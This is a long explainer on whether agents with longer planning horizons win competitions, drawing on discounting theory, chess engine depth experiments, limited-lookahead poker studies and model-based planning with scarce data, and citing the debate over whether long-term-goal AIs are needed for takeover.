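# Does a longer planning horizon reliably give agents an advantage in competition?

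## What a planning horizon is, and the claim that longer ones win

A planning horizon is how far ahead an agent considers consequences when it chooses an action. The agent can be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. Economists, biologists and computer scientists all use the idea, and many of them claim that, other things equal, an agent that looks further ahead will beat one that looks less far. This claim matters in debates about artificial intelligence. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that the fear of losing control to AI depends on the hypothesis that, in several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful. They doubt this hypothesis.

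Two battery makers have the same staff, machines, customers and cash. One chooses whatever brings the most profit this year, and the other chooses whatever brings the most over the next ten. A supplier offers both a production line that costs 5 million now and saves 1 million a year from the third year on. The first firm declines, while the second buys, recovers its money by the end of year seven, and can undercut its rival from then on. This kind of case best supports the claim that longer horizons win, but the result could easily reverse. Demand may collapse in year two, when the second firm has spent its cash and the first has not. A better machine may come out in year four. Or the first firm may wait, see how the new line works, and build a copy at a tenth of the price.

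### Depth, patience and distant goals

People use "long horizon" for several properties, and an agent can have one without the others. One is lookahead depth, the number of moves ahead that an agent computes before it judges a position. Another is patience, the weight an agent gives to later rewards compared with earlier ones. A third is having a long-term goal, which an agent can have even if it plans poorly.

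A chess program may compute lines of play twenty moves long, but Barak and Edelman count its goal, winning the current game, as short-term. They reserve "long-term" for goals on the scale of taking over the world, which require planning over long periods and involve many other agents. A clerk who pays a tenth of every salary into a pension by standing order is the reverse case, because the goal is forty years away but the clerk does no computation to pursue it.

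An agent can also take distant rewards into account without searching ahead during play. OpenAI's *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program that defeated the world champions at Dota 2, a team video game whose matches can last tens of thousands of time steps. During a match, the program's neural network mapped observations directly to actions, without searching possible lines of play. It learned to play for the long term through training in which rewards several minutes away still counted.

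The "time horizons" that the research organisation METR publishes for AI models are easily confused with planning horizons, but they measure task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which the model should succeed with a given probability, usually one half. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) put it at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with an error range from under two hours to over twenty. The figure measures how hard a task is, not how far ahead the model looks or how long it works, since models usually finish much faster than people. An agent could in principle complete a long debugging job by dealing well with each obstacle as it came up.

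Engineers also use "horizon" to mean how long an agent can act, which is different from how far ahead it plans. In *Elastic Horizon* (2026), the horizon is the maximum number of interactions an agent may have with its environment. Giving one model more time to act, by raising that limit from 10 to 30, increased its score on AppWorld, a benchmark of chores in simulated apps, from about 17% to about 60%. Raising the limit further brought little more improvement.

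### How discounting sets a horizon

The usual way to put a number on patience is the discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward loses weight for each step of delay. If an agent expects rewards r₀ now, r₁ after one step, r₂ after two and so on, it values the whole stream at

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

An agent with γ near zero gives later rewards little weight, while one with γ near one values them almost as much as present ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a mathematical reason for discounting: if no reward exceeds some limit and γ is below one, the discounted sum stays finite even when the rewards never end.

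Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 3 in five steps. At a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth 3 × 0.9⁵, or 1.77, so the agent waits. At 0.7, it is worth 3 × 0.7⁵, or 0.50, so the agent takes the immediate reward. The choice changes at a discount factor of about 0.80.

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ). This sum is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that still matter. It is 10 steps at a factor of 0.9, a little over 3 at 0.7, and 100 at 0.99. The weights shrink gradually, so at 0.99 a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37% of its full value, but rewards much further away count for very little. This may explain a result in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025). A program with a factor of 0.99, learning to adjust the settings of another algorithm, matched the benchmark policy on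 problems of size 50 but fell 8% short at size 100, where its 100-step horizon covered less of each run.

Each step in OpenAI Five's training covered 0.133 seconds of play, so a discount factor of 0.9993 gave an effective horizon of about three minutes. OpenAI's researchers then took a skilled version of the program and resumed its training with longer horizons. The win rate kept rising up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though each extension added less than the last. This is good evidence for the claim, because the researchers also continued training at the old horizon for comparison. However, the opponent was a frozen copy of the program from when training resumed, so it could not adapt.

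More patience does not always push a choice in the same direction. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives an example with two branches. The left branch gives an immediate reward of 10. The right branch gives nothing, then a reward of 50, then a loss of 50, so its value is 50γ − 50γ², where γ is the discount factor. That value is 8 when γ is 0.2, so the agent goes left. It rises to 12.5 when γ is 0.5, so the agent goes right, and falls to 4.5 when γ is 0.9, so the agent goes left again. The least and most patient agents both end up with 10, while the middle one ends up with nothing because it gives too little weight to the later loss. Lengthening a horizon can therefore make an agent worse off if the new horizon is still too short.

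### What counts as winning

An "advantage" or a "win" can be measured by an agent's own payoff, its relative payoff or its survival. Its own payoff is what it earns, and its relative payoff is what it earns minus what its rival earns. An agent survives if its share of wealth, population or market does not shrink to zero in the long run.

An agent's own payoff and its payoff relative to rivals can move in opposite directions. Suppose two firms earn 10 each, and one starts a price war that leaves it with 8 and its rival with 3. Its own payoff falls by 2, but its relative payoff rises from 0 to 5. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that when firms have market power, the ones that maximise profit are not necessarily the ones that survive, contrary to what economists used to argue. A firm that gives up some profit lowers its own chance of survival, but if it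 hurts its profit-maximising competitors more than itself, it is still more likely to survive than they are.

A strategy can also have high average earnings and a low chance of survival. A trader who stakes everything in each of ten rounds on a fair coin that either triples the stake or wipes it out has an expected fortune of about 58 times the starting sum, but only a one in 1,024 chance of having any money left. Who wins can also depend on when survivors are counted, because a small handicap can take a long time to drive a competitor out. Robin Hanson observes in *Long Views Are Competitive* that a firm with mildly higher production costs can be fairly sure of lasting another year but is less likely to stay profitable for decades.

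### Why a longer planner should do at least as well

The simplest argument for the claim doesn't depend on data. If two planners are in the same position, the one with the longer horizon can choose any plan the other could, because looking further ahead doesn't remove any actions. It chooses the plan with the best long-run result from a set that includes the short-horizon planner's choice, so it does at least as well in the long run. It does strictly better whenever the short-horizon planner would have passed up a delayed gain worth the wait.

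Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, proved a result of similar form. They fixed the rewards in a small artificial world and asked which policies, meaning rules that assign an action to every situation, could be best for some way the world might work. Every policy that can be best at a low discount factor can also be best at a higher one. At a factor of zero, the only candidate, barring ties, is the policy that always takes the largest immediate reward. At a factor close enough to one, in a world with ten situations and two actions, there are normally at least 256 candidates out of 1,024 possible policies. A far-sighted planner therefore has more policies to choose from, but it is not guaranteed to choose well.

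The argument for longer horizons compares how two planners would each do in the same position, not how they would do competing against each other. Even for a single position, it holds only if the planner's model of the world is accurate, planning uses no time or other resources, rivals do not react to the planner's foresight, and success means the planner's own long-run payoff.

Without an accurate model, the planner with the longer horizon may rank the plans wrongly. Jiang and colleagues found that when a planner has to estimate its model from limited data, a horizon shorter than the one it is scored on can give better results. Samiei and colleagues saw a similar pattern in programs that learned by trial and error to collect 40 rewards scattered over a grid. The programs had effective horizons ranging from 2 steps to infinity, and all were scored on the total they collected. The best horizons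 were 16 and 32 steps. On another task, with a large prize that vanished after a time limit, the best horizon was 128 steps.

Planning further ahead also takes more computing resources. *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports matches between simulated robots that differed only in how many steps ahead a learned model predicted the game during training. The 50-step player beat the 25-step player by an average score of 3.9 to 2.0 and the 10-step player by 3.6 to 1.8, while the 25-step player narrowly beat the 10-step player, 4.3 to 3.7. But the 50-step horizon filled the graphics processor's entire memory, and a team with a fixed amount of memory might have done better to use some of it for a larger network.

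The condition about rivals is easier to overlook. In *When will payoff maximization survive?*, Güth and Peleg (2001) asked when evolution would favour agents who seek only their own material success, if everyone could see everyone else's motives. They showed that this happens only if an agent's success does not depend on what others do, or if others do not change their behaviour in response to its motives. Their subject was motives in general, but foresight raises the same difficulty. If a shopkeeper is known to weigh up every quarrel and drop the ones that cost more than they bring in, neighbours can encroach a little at a time, whereas they would leave alone a shopkeeper with a reputation for blind rage. The calculating shopkeeper can imitate any single outburst but cannot make the neighbours believe it is uncalculated.

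The last condition matters because a planner that maximises its own payoff can still lose on relative payoff, as Schaffer's firms do, or go bankrupt before the long-run gains arrive. Its planning horizon must also cover the whole period over which it is scored. Jiang and colleagues distinguish the evaluation horizon, which belongs to the problem, from the planning horizon, which belongs to the agent, and the copying argument holds only when the two match. Hutter points out in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that for every finite effective horizon, some task needs a longer one.

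These conditions don't fully hold in real contests, and often several fail at once. Chess programs use up clock time when they search deeper, traders act on forecasts that may be wrong, and a bargaining partner who learns that the other side can wait will change the offer.

### Hanson's prediction

In *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson treats the whole history of competition as a contest among organisms, genes and cultures to control the distant future, and remarks that almost all the resulting behaviour has had a short planning horizon. Predators and prey plan short stretches of a chase. Human foragers planned little further than that, and farmers came to plan about a year ahead, storing grain for the winter and seed for the spring, only after a great deal of cultural selection. Organisations now manage modest plans over a few years but fail badly at much larger or longer ones. Hanson nevertheless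 expects competition to keep selecting for units that can take longer views. If it goes on long enough, some units should come to care about the distant future and plan effectively for it, and this advantage should eventually let them dominate. He repeated the prediction two years later in *Abstract Views Are Coming*.

The prediction applies to units that have both the concern and the ability, and Hanson admits that the ability has mostly been missing. He writes that one of the main obstacles to long views is "the typical low quality of long-term plans offered", and he suspects that poor accountability is the cause. Planners can lose their careers over a failed five-year plan, but they may retire before anyone learns that a fifty-year plan has failed.

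His evidence is in an earlier essay, *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*. About 8% of world production goes into projects that cost over a billion dollars each. These tend to take many years, run late and over budget, and usually cost more than they return. He adds that futurists do badly at predicting important events even a few decades ahead. The evidence on projects is weaker than it looks because they are huge as well as slow, and nobody has compared them with the same projects planned over a shorter span. The forecasting record is also hard to judge. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* reviewed past forecasting exercises that looked at least ten years ahead and found many of the predictions too vague to score.

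If longer planning horizons give an advantage, it is odd that so few organisations have them. Hanson notes that financial returns have long been well above economic growth, so a patient organisation could buy influence over the future cheaply by saving. He considers three explanations: that genes still set people's time preferences, that humans reason too badly about the far future for anyone to trust their plans, and that cultures learn slowly and have found long-term methods only in a few areas, such as winning converts and indoctrinating the young. He leans towards the third.

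The explanation from genes implies that selection need not favour ever greater patience. In *Evolution of time preference by natural selection* (1994), Rogers calculated the time preference at which no mutation that changed it could spread, including one for more patience. The result was an interest rate of ln 2 per generation, or about 2% a year. At that rate a benefit loses half its weight with each generation of delay, and the effective horizon is about fifty years. Hanson accepts the halving as a fair description of organisms that reproduce by sex, whose children carry half their genes. His forecast therefore depends on cultures and organisations, which do not reproduce that way and which, by his own account, have yet to find a good general method for making long-term plans.

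## Search depth in chess and poker programs

Chess is close to the best case for the claim that a longer planning horizon gives an advantage. The rules give a program an exact model of what every move does, and the goal never changes. The game is also zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is always the other's loss, so a program that raises its own payoff also raises its payoff relative to its opponent's. Opponents also gain nothing by reacting to a planner's foresight, because a program that could search every line of play to the end could announce its whole plan in advance and still get the same result. But search takes time, and chess is far too large to search to the end, so programs have to stop somewhere and estimate the value of the positions they have reached.

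Chess is zero-sum, so two players who both look further ahead cannot both do worse, but competitors in games that are not zero-sum can. Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta (2018), in *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing*, analysed two competing firms that each choose how much of a good to produce. If both look two moves ahead instead of one, they produce 12.5% more between them. Customers gain from the lower price, but with straight-line demand and no production costs, the firms' combined profit falls by about 16%.

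### Minimax and the cost of depth

A chess program looks ahead by building a tree of possible moves, replies, and replies to those replies. One move by one player is a ply. At the depth limit, an evaluation function gives each position a score. The program then works backwards from those scores, taking the highest at its own turns and the lowest at the opponent's. This method, called minimax search, assumes that the opponent will always find the most damaging reply.

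Suppose a program counts a pawn as 1 point, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and must choose between two moves. Move A wins a pawn whatever the opponent does. Move B wins a rook, but one of the opponent's 30 possible replies captures the program's queen. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) uses a similar choice to explain worst-case reasoning. A one-ply search scores A at 1 and B at 5, so the program plays B. A two-ply search finds the capture and lowers B to 5 − 9 = −4, so the program plays A. A three-ply search might find that the program can take the opponent's queen in return, which raises B back to 5. In that case, the two-ply program is the only one of the three to choose the worse move, as the agent with the middle horizon did in the earlier two-branch example.

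Deeper search requires much more computation. A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, so each extra ply multiplies the number of final positions by about 35. A four-ply search has about 1.5 million final positions (35⁴), and an eight-ply search has about 2.25 trillion. The latest version of Stockfish, the leading engine, can search over 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware. At that speed, searching all 2.25 trillion would take about 75 minutes for a single move.

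Alpha-beta pruning removes much of this work without changing the answer. In the two-ply search above, the program has already calculated that A is worth 1. Once it finds the reply to B that leaves it at −4, it can skip B's other 29 replies, because B cannot be worth more than −4. The saving depends on searching the strongest moves first. With b moves per position and an even depth d, perfect ordering cuts the number of final positions from bᵈ to about twice its square root, 2 × bᵈᐟ². For eight plies that is 3 million positions, which Stockfish could search in under a hundredth of a second.

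At best, alpha-beta lets a program look twice as far ahead for the same work. The work still grows exponentially with depth, since two more plies multiply it by 35. Modern engines go deeper by also skipping moves that merely look bad, at some risk of missing a good one.

### The same engine at different depths

The cleanest test of depth is a match between two copies of one engine, with one copy searching a ply deeper. Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 200 means 76%, counting a draw as half a win.

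The early chess program Belle gained roughly 200 rating points per ply between depths of three and nine, with little sign of a slowdown. A later experiment with the commercial program Fritz 6 went up to 12 plies and used 3,000 games per match, far more than earlier tests. An extra ply was worth 169 points at a depth of 6 but only 84 at a depth of 12. As depth increased, the copy that searched deeper won fewer games and drew more, but lost about as often as before. Haworth recalculated the statistics and found stronger evidence of diminishing returns than the original analysis had.

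*Experiments*, on the computer-chess site rebel13.nl, extended the test with matches for Stockfish 9, from 2018, and ProDeo 2.2, an engine of an older design. The table shows how many Elo points each engine gained from one more ply at selected depths.

| Depth of the shallower copy, in plies | Stockfish 9 | ProDeo 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 429 |
| 4 | 150 | 244 |
| 8 | 254 | 142 |
| 12 | 124 | 102 |
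| 15 | 83 | 98 |
| 20 | 29 | not tested |
| 25 | 31 | not tested |

The deeper copy scored above half in 44 of the 45 matches and exactly half in the other, between Stockfish at 31 plies and Stockfish at 30. That match had only 100 games, too few to distinguish a gain of 30 points from no gain. Past about 20 plies, extra depth helped Stockfish much less.

Stockfish gains little from its first few plies because it discards most moves early. This also makes depth a poor basis for comparing engines. Depth measures how far an engine's main lines reach, so two engines can reach the same depth while examining very different numbers of moves. ProDeo scored 92% against the slightly older Stockfish 8 when both were limited to four plies, but 30% when both were limited to 12.

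rebel13.nl also reports what happened when one copy of Stockfish 9 had twice as much thinking time as the other. The doubling was worth 109 points at 40 moves in 15 seconds and about 45 at 40 moves in 20 minutes, though the second figure comes from only 100 games. In all these matches, the deeper copy got its extra computing without giving anything up. In a tournament, both sides have the same clock, so a team that wants more depth has to get it through faster hardware, better pruning or a simpler evaluation. Whether that is worth doing depends on what else the team could have improved.

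### When deeper search chooses worse moves

Deeper search could in principle have made these programs weaker. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Dana Nau and others studied artificial games in which looking further ahead made a program more likely to choose a bad move, an effect they called lookahead pathology. The rules in these games were exact, so the problem came entirely from the evaluation function, which misjudged some of the positions where the search stopped.

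A small calculation shows how searching deeper can make a program's evaluations less accurate. Suppose every position in a game has two legal moves and is either won or lost for the player whose turn it is. Wins and losses are distributed randomly across the tree, with wins making up about 62% of positions at every level, and the program's evaluation gets 10% of positions wrong, at random. A position is lost when both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. If the program looks one ply ahead, it wrongly evaluates a lost position as won whenever it misjudges either of the two successors, which happens 19% of the time. Its error rate on won positions is lower, at about 7%. The overall error rate rises from 10% with no search to 11.7% with one ply and 14.1% with two.

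The result reverses if neighbouring positions resemble each other. If all four positions two plies ahead have the same true value as the current one, a two-ply search with the same 10% evaluation error is wrong only 2% to 4% of the time, because one misjudged position rarely changes the outcome of the search.

Chess is much closer to this second game. A player who is a rook ahead will usually still be ahead a few moves later. *Research Re* (2024) states that minimax does not gain much from depth unless the value of a position is strongly correlated with the values of the positions that follow it. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), Nau and colleagues concluded in 2010 that pathology is worst when a game combines many legal moves, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and an evaluation function with few distinct values. Chess has many legal moves,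 but its neighbouring positions are similar, and its engines use many distinct values because they score positions in hundredths of a pawn.

Chess also has checkmates at many different depths, and a program that finds one no longer has to estimate anything. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, tested how much this matters by running a program with each of two evaluation functions. Deeper search made play worse when the function detected wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it detected them at various levels.

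Nau and colleagues found pathology (where deeper search leads to worse decisions) in certain parts of chess and in some variations of Kalah, a game in which players move seeds between pits. For chess as a whole, though, the self-play matches are strong evidence that engines evaluate positions well enough for extra depth to help. A planner that also had to learn the rules from experience would face another source of error.

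### Learned judgement in place of search

A program that could evaluate every position perfectly would need to look only one ply ahead. More accurate evaluation can therefore replace some search depth. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* compared Stockfish's older, hand-written evaluation with a neural network. At high search counts, the network version played as well as the older one while examining a sixteenth as many positions. The older evaluation ran about twice as fast, so with equal thinking time the network's lead shrank from about 100 points to 50 or 60.

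Leela Chess Zero, Stockfish's main rival, relies even more on judgement. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on the lines that a neural network rates highly instead of searching every move to a fixed depth. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that replacing Leela's network with a newer design of about the same size raised its rating by over 100 points at each of three time limits. With the new networks, Leela beat Stockfish in the final of a cup held by the Top Chess Engine Championship, an online contest for engines, and won both of the championship's Swiss-format events. Stockfish was still ahead in April 2026 on the rating list quoted by *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), with 3652 points to Leela's 3444.

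Other researchers removed search altogether. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16 to score every legal move in the positions from 10 million human games, which produced about 15 billion scores. They trained a neural network with 270 million parameters to predict these scores. During play, the network scores each legal move in the current position and plays the one with the highest score, without looking further ahead. It reached a rating of 2895 against humans in fast games on the website Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster strength.

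Against other engines the same network did much worse, with a rating of 2299. Stockfish, searching for 50 milliseconds per legal move, was rated 2711 in the same tournament. These comparisons mix differences in search with differences in training, but Ruoss and colleagues also tested Leela's network with and without search:

| How the program chose its move | Leela | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Network's preferred move | 2292 | 1777 |
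| Network's score for each position one ply ahead | 2418 | 1992 |
| Tree search with 400 simulations | 2858 | 2470 |

Leela and AlphaZero provide the best evidence in chess that search still adds something that good judgement does not. For Leela, the gap between the first and last rows is 566 points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 96% for the version that searches. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program on which Leela builds, gained even more from search.

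The latest results narrow the gap only a little. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, started from the strongest search-free network, Leela's newer one, rated 2374. Further self-play training, still without search, added at most 17 points. They avoid the word "grandmaster". The ratings behind that label come from fast online games or contests between engines, and nobody has tested these networks at the slow time limits of classical chess. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), which does use the label, reports five wins in five games against one human rated above 2100.

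The search-free network gets worse at finding forced checkmates as they get longer. Miłosz and colleagues gave it positions with a forced checkmate and counted a position as solved only if it chose every move correctly. It solved 99.9% of mates in one move, 92.6% of mates in three and 58.0% of mates in five. A version trained only on puzzles raised its general puzzle score from 93.9% to 96.8% but lost about 258 rating points, so a program can get better at finding forced wins while becoming a weaker player overall.

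Learned judgement can also fail when the game changes. The variant Chess960 shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces but keeps the ordinary rules of movement, so a searching program can calculate as before. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) notes that the search-free network of Ruoss and colleagues drops closer to amateur level in this variant.

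All of these networks have some foresight. Ruoss and colleagues' network learned from scores that would have taken one Stockfish process about 8,864 days to compute, and Leela's learned from the results of its own searches. As with OpenAI Five, much of the computation behind this foresight took place during training. Some lookahead may also happen inside the network, since Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence that one of Leela's networks represents the best moves for future turns while choosing its current move. Strong chess without search is weak evidence that an agent could do well while pursuing only immediate results, because all of these networks choose moves to win the whole game.

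### Planning depth in human players

Human players face the same trade-off between depth and judgement, and researchers have disagreed about which of the two makes an expert. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess players at every level thought in much the same way, by looking ahead. According to Mirrokni and colleagues' account of his work, stronger players were better at evaluating positions and at choosing which lines to extend and which to drop.

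Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) found that planning depth increased with expertise among people playing a board game simpler than chess, in which the aim is to get four pieces in a row. They estimated how far ahead people had planned from the moves they made. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) draws a parallel with a chess network in which computation moves to later layers as the skill level rises, although using later layers is not the same as looking more moves ahead.

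The two findings are compatible. A player who quickly dismisses bad moves has fewer lines to follow and can follow each one further with the same effort, so good judgement may itself lead to deeper search. Unlike the engine matches, the human studies do not hold judgement fixed while varying depth, so they do not show how much of an expert's advantage would remain if judgement were equal.

### Exploiting a short-sighted poker player

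In the engine matches, the deeper copy had no information that its opponent was shallower, so it played as if against an equal. In *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games*, Kroer and Sandholm (2020) studied how much more a planner could win by using such information in poker, where players cannot see each other's cards.

In Kroer and Sandholm's model, a full planner considers the whole game and commits to a strategy first. A limited player then responds to that strategy, but looks only a fixed number of plies ahead, scores the positions there with an evaluation function, and takes the action with the highest expected score. Kroer and Sandholm set these scores to the positions' values in an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing alone. This favors the limited player, who would not normally know such values. They then added random errors of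 various sizes to the scores and averaged the full planner's winnings over at least 1,000 runs for each setting.

The study used two very small games. Kuhn poker has three cards, a king, a queen and a jack. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card, then they play a single round of betting with one-chip bets. The game tree has 55 nodes, or points that play can reach. KJ uses two kings and two jacks. Each player gets a private card and can bet two chips, then a shared card appears and the players can bet four. A player who pairs the shared card wins, and if neither does, they split the pot. KJ has 199 nodes.

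In Kuhn poker with the full planner acting first, the planner could exploit an opponent who looked one ply ahead, even when that opponent's scores were exact. An opponent who looked two plies ahead with exact scores could not be exploited and secured the value of the game, which is the average result when both sides play perfectly. If the second player raises, the first can only fold or call, which ends the hand, so two plies are enough for the second player to see to the end of every hand. The result therefore shows the value of seeing the end of the game and cannot be read as a typical gain from one more ply.

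KJ is a better test because hands last longer. When the errors were small, a lookahead of one did significantly worse than a lookahead of two. As the errors grew, the gap shrank until both did about equally badly. In both games, the full planner had more to exploit when the scores were noisier. This effect is milder than lookahead pathology, since the deeper player did not fall behind, but the cause is similar, in that looking further helps little if the scores found there are mostly noise.

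The type of error also mattered. In those runs, errors affected every score, including the payoffs at the end of a hand. Kroer and Sandholm also tried a version in which the final payoffs were exact and errors built up with distance from the end. In that version, the extra ply kept more of its advantage, and the gap between the two depths was widest in KJ with the full planner in the second seat. Searching deeper seems to help most when it brings a player closer to outcomes it can score reliably, such as checkmate in chess.

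A player who looks only a few moves ahead can be at a disadvantage even when it evaluates positions exactly. Kroer and Sandholm constructed a game in which the limited player knows every position's equilibrium value and still earns less than the value of the game. Those values are calculated on the assumption that the opponent will play the equilibrium strategy later on, so an opponent who plans further ahead and has committed to a different strategy can exploit the mistake.

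The full planner also needs enough computing time and an accurate model of its opponent. It can compute its best strategy quickly against an opponent who looks one ply ahead, sees all the cards and breaks ties by a fixed rule. If the opponent looks two plies ahead or cannot see all the cards, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Kroer and Sandholm's program solved most KJ cases in under two seconds but could not finish Leduc poker, with 1,935 nodes, in two hours. The planner must also know its opponent's evaluation function. Kroer and Sandholm warn that the opponent may be able to exploit a planner that gets this function wrong. The experiments therefore measure the value of a long horizon combined with close knowledge of the opponent, and a long horizon alone would help less.

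Hidden information can make ordinary lookahead harmful. In *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubíček, Burch and Lisý (2023) describe a late position in a small version of Battleships, where each player has one ship left in one of two possible places. If a program searches only the situations consistent with its own board, its ship is in its true location in every one. The search therefore models the opponent as if they knew that location and would sink the ship at once. It evaluates every move as a loss, so the program plays at random, although it has a real chance of winning.

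The remedy is for the search to include the situations that the opponent still considers possible, and to allow for different ways the opponent might have played earlier. Kubíček and colleagues added this kind of search to a trained network. The network with search beat the network alone in Battleships and in Goofspiel, a bidding card game. In Leduc poker and a small version of Goofspiel, where they could measure how much a perfect opponent would win, the network with search was no easier to exploit than the network alone, and sometimes harder.

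## Planning with a model learned from limited data

Chess and poker programs start with exact rules, but most agents have to learn the effects of their actions from experience. A delivery firm estimates how long its routes take, and an investor estimates how often new restaurants fail. When these estimates are based on few observations, an agent can earn more over a long period by planning over a shorter period. Jiang and colleagues explained why and tested the explanation on a thousand small artificial worlds. Their agents had no rivals, so the results bear on competition only indirectly.

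### Planning loss

Jiang and colleagues describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (possible situations), a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

As before, the evaluation horizon is part of the problem and the planning horizon is part of the agent, and each has its own discount factor. The agent counts how often each action led to each state, treats those frequencies as the true probabilities, and picks the policy that is best under them at its planning discount factor.

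The planning loss is the value of the best possible policy minus the value of the policy the agent picked. Both values are measured in the real world, not in the agent's model, using the evaluation discount factor. If this difference depends on where the agent starts, the planning loss is the largest difference across starting points.

### A courier with five observations

A courier earns 1 a day in her home town. She could move to another town for good, which would cost her a day's earnings. After that she would earn 2 a day if she found regular customers and nothing if she did not. Her true chance of finding them is 0.4, but she knows only that three of the five couriers who moved there before her found customers, so she estimates the chance at 0.6.

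With an evaluation discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. Moving is worth 0.9 × 20 × p, or 18p, where p is the chance of finding customers. The true chance is 0.4, which makes moving worth 7.2, but she estimates it at 0.6, which makes moving seem worth 10.8. If she plans with a discount factor of 0.9, she moves and gets 2.8 less on average than if she had stayed. If she plans with 0.5, staying seems to be worth 2 and moving only 0.5 × 4 × 0.6, or 1.2, so she stays and gets 10. With that discount factor, moving would have looked only as good as staying even if all five couriers had succeeded.

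When the true chance is 0.4, three or more couriers out of five will succeed about 32% of the time, so the patient courier makes this mistake in about a third of cases. If she can choose among ten such towns, each with a true chance of 0.4 and its own record of five couriers, the probability that at least one looks better than home is about 98%. She will almost always move, and she will pick the town with the luckiest record. She is overfitting to the records. When there are many options and little data, the option that looks best often does so because of error in the estimates.

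The short horizon that protects an agent from false prospects also makes it ignore real ones. Planning with 0.5, the courier would stay at home even if the true chance were 0.8, when moving is worth 14.4. If there is one town, and its true chance is either 0.4 or 0.8, the shorter horizon gives better results on average only when the higher chance has a probability below about 18%.

### Why errors cost more over a longer horizon

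Jiang and colleagues proved an upper limit on the planning loss that holds with high probability. Let T be the effective horizon of the evaluation discount factor, H the effective horizon of the planning discount factor, R the largest possible reward per step, and n the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state. The limit can then take this form:

planning loss ≤ R(T − H) + 2RH²√(L/2n)

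L is a logarithm that grows slowly with the confidence required and with the number of states, actions and candidate policies. A candidate policy is one that could be best under some possible way the world works.

R(T − H) is the loss from ignoring later rewards. It grows as the agent shortens its planning horizon and is zero when that horizon matches the true one. The rest of the formula is the loss from errors in the model, which falls as the agent shortens its horizon or gathers more data. The total loss is usually smallest at an intermediate horizon. If L stays roughly constant, the best planning horizon grows with the square root of the amount of data, so an agent needs four times as many observations to justify planning twice as far ahead.

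The planning horizon is linked to overfitting because raising the discount factor never removes a candidate policy, meaning a policy that is best in some possible world. Suppose a policy is best in one world at a discount factor of 0.5. The proof slows that world down by adding an eight-in-nine chance that any action leaves the agent where it is. At a discount factor of 0.9, the agent ranks all policies in the slowed world exactly as it ranked them in the original world at 0.5, so the same policy is best and remains a candidate.

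Jiang and colleagues emphasise this link between horizon and overfitting, but it matters less in their formula than the H² factor. In a world with ten states and two actions, going from one candidate policy to all 1,024 raises the formula's limit on the loss from model errors by about 43%, if the limit has to hold with 95% probability. Going from an effective horizon of 1 to one of 100 multiplies the limit by 10,000. A longer horizon raises the limit mostly because the same small errors affect the agent's calculations over many more steps.

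The formula is too loose for choosing a horizon. In the same ten-state world, with rewards of at most 1 and a true horizon of 100 steps, no policy can lose more than 100. Under the formula, planning 10 steps ahead becomes the best choice only after the agent has tried each action in each state about 11,000 times, and even then the guaranteed limit on the loss is about 95. The formula also applies only if the agent knows the rewards exactly. Jiang and colleagues proved a second limit for agents that must estimate the rewards as well, but for that limit they relied on simulations to show that the loss from model errors rises with the horizon.

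### How the best horizon moves with the data

For their main experiment, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds with ten states and two actions. Each action could lead to any of five states, with random probabilities. The evaluation discount factor was 0.99. The agent learned from 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions each. The researchers repeated this with 1,000 data sets of each size and compared eleven planning discount factors between 0 and 0.99.

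The best planning discount factor rose with the amount of data, both on average and in almost every individual world. But even with 50 runs, or about 25 tries of each action in each state, the best factor averaged less than 0.65. This gives an effective planning horizon of less than three steps, although the agent was scored over about a hundred steps.

A related test showed the usual pattern of overfitting. Longer planning horizons always gave better results when the researchers scored each policy inside the agent's own estimated model, but when they scored the same policies in the real world, results improved up to a point and then got worse. An agent that checks its plans only against its own model will therefore conclude that it should plan as far ahead as possible.

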